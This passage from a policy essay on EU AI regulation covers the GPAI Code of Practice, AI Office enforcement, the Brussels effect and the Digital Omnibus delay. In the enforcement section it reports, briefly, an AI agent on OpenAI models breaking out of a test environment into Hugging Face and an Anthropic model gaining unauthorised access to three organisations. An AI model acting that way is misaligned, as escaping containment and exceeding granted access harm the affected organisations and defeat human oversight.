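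Rights groups had the opposite complaint. In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), they protested that the third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, to a list providers could ignore. The drafters replied that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with these risks better. CDT answered in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the other laws do not cover risks that come from the models themselves.

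On this point, the rights groups had the better argument. The platform law, for example, does not regulate how developers build or train models. Moës's argument that bias can start with the provider's training data supports them too. The final Code requires providers to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but risks to those rights are not among the four that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. WITNESS concluded that the drafters had put private interests ahead of civil society's requests.

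Another objection is that the Code relies too much on the companies it is meant to restrain. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that the influence of large American companies could lead the Code to just legitimise what they already did. The final text partly supports this worry, because each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. For example, an outside evaluator can find that a model helps people write malware, but the company decides how much help is too much. In the drafters' defence, there was no agreed standard to use instead, and the AI Office can challenge a company's criteria.

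By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Mistral had lobbied against binding rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Days before the AI Office gained its powers, the public learned that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

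The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests covered the safety of the most advanced models. Others covered copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content.

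In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

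The Act may not cover these incidents, because the OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and the Act generally exempts testing before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

Critics also think the Office is too slow. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Voss found enforcement "not on the level" he would like and thought the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology. But the Office started quickly by the Commission's standards. When the EU's rules for large online platforms took effect in August 2023, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office questioned dozens of companies within a month. However, no Article 92 evaluation or fine had become public by early December 2026, so its powers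 beyond asking questions remain untested.

The Future Society wants the Office to use its powers. In November 2026 it joined other organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. This repeats the homework argument from three years earlier, before the law was in force.

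Moës now has a formal role in checking developers. In November 2026 he attended a meeting of the Act's advisory forum as vice-chair of the Scientific Panel. The panel's warnings can lead the Office to evaluate a model, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The panel's experts must be independent of AI providers, and The Future Society declares no commercial interests. But a company evaluated after a panel warning may well point out that the panel's vice-chair comes from an organisation that campaigned for tougher enforcement.

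## Can EU rules survive pressure to weaken them and shape AI governance elsewhere?

The AI Office has no authority over a model with no connection to the EU. But in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Moës said European rules might still matter to the rest of the world because of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU.

### How EU rules spread

EU rules can spread abroad through companies and governments. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. Governments elsewhere also copy EU laws into their own.

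Moës used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example of both. Large foreign companies, including American ones, had adopted its requirements to keep access to the European market. He also said the Commission was proud that legislators from countries such as Brazil, Japan and India came to Brussels to get the text and used it in debates at home. California had passed a similar law.

A company has to follow the GDPR for its European customers, so the law has spread only if the company treats customers elsewhere the same way.

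Jared Brown, the other guest, suggested calling it the "Brussels and the Sacramento effect", after California's capital. California would be the world's sixth or seventh largest economy if it were a country, so rules it shares with the EU are hard for any large company to ignore. But Brown doubted this advantage would last. Critics were already attacking both privacy laws, and other governments might try to legislate first next time, which would leave the EU as only one of several places to copy from.

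Moës said countries that did not want to spend years debating AI might instead build on the OECD's AI principles, as many legislators had once done with its privacy principles. The AI principles are not binding, so governments that started from them could end up with much weaker laws than the EU's.

### Is an AI race inevitable?

A common objection to strict rules is that a rival without them will pull ahead. The podcast's host raised a version of this when he asked whether it was rational for countries to race for more capable AI. Moës thought racing was rational only if nobody changed the rules of the game.

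Some invented numbers show what he meant. Suppose that two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, and that the table gives the benefit to A and then to B:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing than by holding back, and the same is true for B. So both race and get one point each, although each would get three if both held back. Moës compared this to the tragedy of the commons, the subject of his thesis.

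His solution was an "institutional entrepreneur", someone who builds an institution that both sides accept as legitimate. The institution makes each side's promise credible and enforces it. In the example, a penalty of 2 points for racing is enough, because a country that races alone then gets 2 points, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. But the institution also has to catch cheating at least half the time, or the expected penalty falls below 1 point and a country can again expect to score more by racing alone than by holding back.

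Moës admitted that building such an institution is costly, but he didn't think the cost justified giving up. He cited nuclear treaties, which he called far from perfect, as evidence that rivals can reach agreements. He also thought countries had little reason to compete over safety technology, since everyone benefits from it. Brown added that the benefits of racing depend on how dangerous people think it is. If both governments came to believe that a race could end in disaster for everyone, the 4 in the table would shrink and they would need less enforcement.

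This is a good reply to the claim that a race is inevitable, but it does not solve the hardest part. Moës said that The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute were already doing this kind of work. These organisations can bring American and Chinese officials together, as The Future Society did at a technology summit in 2018, but they cannot penalise either government.

EU law comes closer to his idea, at least for companies. A developer that delays a release to test its model knows that competitors selling in Europe have the same duty and face the same fines. But that doesn't help with a race between governments, and the AI Act exempts military uses.

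### The summits in Britain and France

By this standard, the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 was a disappointment. Moës told The Innovator that very few independent representatives of civil society had attended, and that the outcome was "self-imposed, self-assessed commitments". He thought the EU had a moral obligation to provide simple, concrete rules. His criticism was a little harsh, since the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI's risks at the summit, but the declaration was not binding and left companies free to judge their own safety.

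He made a similar complaint about the proposed international panel on AI safety, which he said would study the risks without acting on them. But he wanted a stronger response "in parallel", so he was not against research as such. His own organisation, The Future Society, had once published an article called *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, which is listed on its *International AI Governance* page.

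The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI. The panel's first report informed a meeting in Geneva to which the UN invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel assesses evidence and has no power over developers, so Moës's criticism would apply to it too. Still, a shared assessment may help governments agree on the dangers, and they are unlikely to agree on what to do about them otherwise.

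The Future Society had a formal role in the next big Western summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. With four French partners, it ran an official consultation of more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, and was itself responsible for the experts. Its interim report drew on the first 84 of them and called for four shifts in AI governance. The final report, summarised in The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, set out five priorities:

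- **Global governance:** international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and a real say for civil society and poorer countries.
- **Safety standards:** a public report card on whether companies keep their commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight.
- **Education:** a global programme on AI and critical thinking, with a task force on disruption to jobs.
- **Environment:** mandatory efficiency standards and a ranking of AI systems by their environmental performance.
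- **Public interest:** AI for healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

The summit produced a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott counts 58 countries among its signatories but finds nothing concrete in it about AI risks or safety. The statement does not even mention the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the British summit. Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good?* notes that the United States and the UK did not sign.

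The hosts had changed the summit's focus as well as its name. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that President Macron no longer presented the European approach around fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas behind the AI Act. Instead, he promoted France's nuclear power as a source of energy for AI. US Vice President JD Vance also wanted to talk about opportunities rather than risks.

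The Future Society later published an article on whether the summit had delivered what citizens and experts wanted. It summed up the consultation's message as "constructive vigilance". Whether Moës gave his own verdict is unconfirmed. Of the five priorities, the summit did worst on safety standards, because its statement had nothing concrete on risk and so set no thresholds for oversight. The consultation gave The Future Society access to the preparations, but governments decided what to sign.

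The organisation has since concentrated on red lines, things that no AI system should do or be used for. It helped organise a *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 70 organisations signed. At its Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025, 76 experts discussed red lines behind closed doors. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that they wanted enforceable technical thresholds, ways to verify compliance, and standards based on existing international law. Participants discussed weapons of mass destruction, lethal autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, AI control of critical infrastructure, and large-scale manipulation.

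Participants at the meeting also discussed how to tell when a system is approaching a red line. They suggested that reports of AI incidents could give early warning and show where new lines are needed. The Future Society concluded that no single jurisdiction can deal with all these risks. It prefers to work through existing international forums and sees a useful role for "middle powers", countries with some influence that are not superpowers. This approach is more realistic than waiting for the US and China to agree, but a red line that only middle powers accept would not bind the US or China, where most leading developers are based.

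### The campaign to delay the Act

While The Future Society sought agreement abroad, the Act was losing support in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that the heads of leading European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop" in early July 2025. They thought the Act was too complex and would make Europe less competitive. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had already called the EU's barriers to technological innovation "onerous" in an influential 2024 report.

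Business groups also complained about the number of laws. FEDIL's *Position paper on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from Luxembourg's main business federation, lists seven EU instruments, among them the GDPR, several cybersecurity laws and the AI Act. FEDIL accepts that each responds to a legitimate concern, but argues that together they have become a patchwork that companies struggle to navigate. The European AI Forum (2025) made a similar argument on behalf of start-ups and wanted simpler rules on data, transparency and cybersecurity as well as AI.

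The Commission gave a narrower official reason for a delay, which was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. In 2023 it had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but the two bodies missed the August 2025 deadline. The standards are voluntary, but the Commission argued that without them companies would not know what to do and authorities would not know what to check.

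Opponents of the delay objected to the process as much as the result. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the EU spent years negotiating the law and should not have reopened it before some of its most important provisions had started to apply. EDRi also fears that success with this law will encourage companies to lobby against other digital laws. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), criticises the Commission for skipping a full impact assessment and the required public consultations. It expects large American technology companies to benefit most.

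The best argument for delaying the law is that the standards are not finished. A small company that makes recruitment software cannot easily test for "robustness" if nobody has settled what to measure. But companies help write the standards, so postponing the law whenever the standards are late gives companies that dislike it a reason to work slowly.

The argument from competitiveness is weaker. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* points out that the Act is unlikely to explain why Europe lags behind in AI, since many of its provisions had not taken effect. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which wants strong rules, but the point about timing is sound. Companies may invest less because they expect the rules to be a burden, but that can hardly explain a gap that existed before the law did.

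It is unconfirmed whether Moës or The Future Society took a public position on the clock-stop or the Digital Omnibus. Their earlier arguments weigh against both. In January 2024, before the final votes on the Act, The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged governments to allow "no further delay" and said that businesses needed legal certainty. Reopening a law just before its main rules apply reduces that certainty. The organisation doesn't consider the Act finished, though. In May 2026 it promoted a Tech Policy Press article called *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

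The campaign also showed a weakness in how Moës and his colleagues described the politics. The 2024 statement said that European industry groups and small businesses, among others, "overwhelmingly" favoured the Act. In 2023 Moës had told European companies to "wake up", because foreign developers were trying to push responsibility onto them. He also accused large American companies of asking for regulation in the United States while lobbying hard against it in the EU, where it might happen. Yet in 2025 the heads of established European companies, which he had said the rules would protect, asked for a pause. They may have misjudged their interests, but they are just as likely to have expected the high-risk rules to cost them more than duties on model providers would save them.

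### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026. The companies got their pause for one part of the Act but not for the other:

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Software for recruitment or credit decisions | Models behind ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Original start | August 2026 for most rules | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
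| Effect of the Omnibus | Later start | Same dates |
| Practical guidance | Technical standards, which missed their deadline | Code of Practice, ready in July 2025 |

Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest, or by August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, the proposal changed timing and procedure but not the Act's risk levels or the content of its main duties.

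The final law also lets more companies comply with some requirements in a simplified way. ECNL, a group that defends civil society organisations, reports in *AI Omnibus* that this option now covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover below €150 million. The Commission has yet to explain what "simplified" means. ECNL calls the law harmful deregulation but says that many of the worst proposals failed. The law adds one new restriction, a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which legislators wrote after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced such images.

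Some people who wanted lighter regulation were unhappy too. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels has only gained time. That is a fair description, since the same duties will arrive later unless companies use the delay to campaign for another one.

The general-purpose chapter probably survived partly because the Code was ready, so the Commission could not use the same reason to postpone the duties the Code explains.

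The result fits Moës's priorities better than those of the digital rights groups, because he focused first on the few developers of the most capable models. The model provider's paperwork does little to help an applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool. In 2024, The Future Society warned that without the Act people would lack its protections for at least two more years. If the high-risk rules start in December 2027, people will have waited almost four years for them.

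### Is anyone following the EU?

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code of Practice, with Meta the main exception. Chatham House takes this to mean that technology companies complain about Brussels but will mostly try to comply. That is good evidence that the rules work inside the EU, but weaker evidence of a Brussels effect because, as with the GDPR, a company can satisfy European regulators without changing what it does elsewhere.

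EU rules can affect AI models used elsewhere because a developer usually trains a model once and offers it in many countries. If EU law makes the developer test whether the model can help build a bioweapon, and the developer fixes what it finds, users in Brazil get the safer model too. Better protection against theft of the model also benefits people outside the EU. A summary of training data written for the EU, however, helps people abroad only because they can read it.

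A developer can also release its best models in Europe later, or not at all. The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting the European market more than they dislike its rules. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, warned that the Code would "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe, though he had an interest in saying so. Several developers had published safety policies before their duties under the Act began, so it is hard to tell which safety work EU law caused.

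The evidence that other countries have copied the EU's law is weaker. The Future Society's report on the Athens Roundtable mentions emerging frameworks in South Korea, Canada, Brazil, the UK and Japan, but doesn't claim that they came from the EU. These frameworks also differ a lot. South Korea has a binding AI law, which took effect in January 2026, while Japan's 2025 law mostly promotes AI and contains no fines for developers.

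California again offers the closest parallel, as Brown might have expected. Its 2025 law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It also uses a training compute threshold, 10^26 operations, to decide which models it covers. This resembles the EU's approach, but both drew on the same international debate, so the similarity does not prove that California copied the EU. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 does not require developers to bring in outside evaluators.

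Brown was right that the EU's advantage might not last, though most other governments did not hurry to regulate first. Many moved towards lighter rules, and the US government opposed the European ones. In Paris, Vance called for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. After the EU and the United States reached a trade deal in 2025, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out more talks about what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies". A government thinking of copying the AI Act now has to consider American retaliation as well as the law's merits.

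The Omnibus also makes the Act less attractive for other countries to copy. The EU cannot show them how its high-risk rules work in practice, because most of those rules do not apply yet. EDRi also points out that companies can still export AI systems that the Act bans within the EU.

Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, thinks the Act is a poor model. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called it a "dog's dinner" at a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026. He objected that legislators had added rules for generative AI to an older draft without asking whether they needed a different law. He compared this to building a plane in flight and said the result could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage. He also complained that the EU has 27 national data protection authorities, all applying an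 older law to a technology it was not written for.

Clegg is right about the history, and the two halves of the Act fit together awkwardly. But his complaint about national authorities doesn't apply to the general-purpose chapter, which the Commission enforces. In the same interview he said that AI companies cannot go on marking their own homework, a comparison Moës used in 2023. He also called for baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everyone, though not necessarily testing before release. Those standards are close to what the late additions to the Act require.
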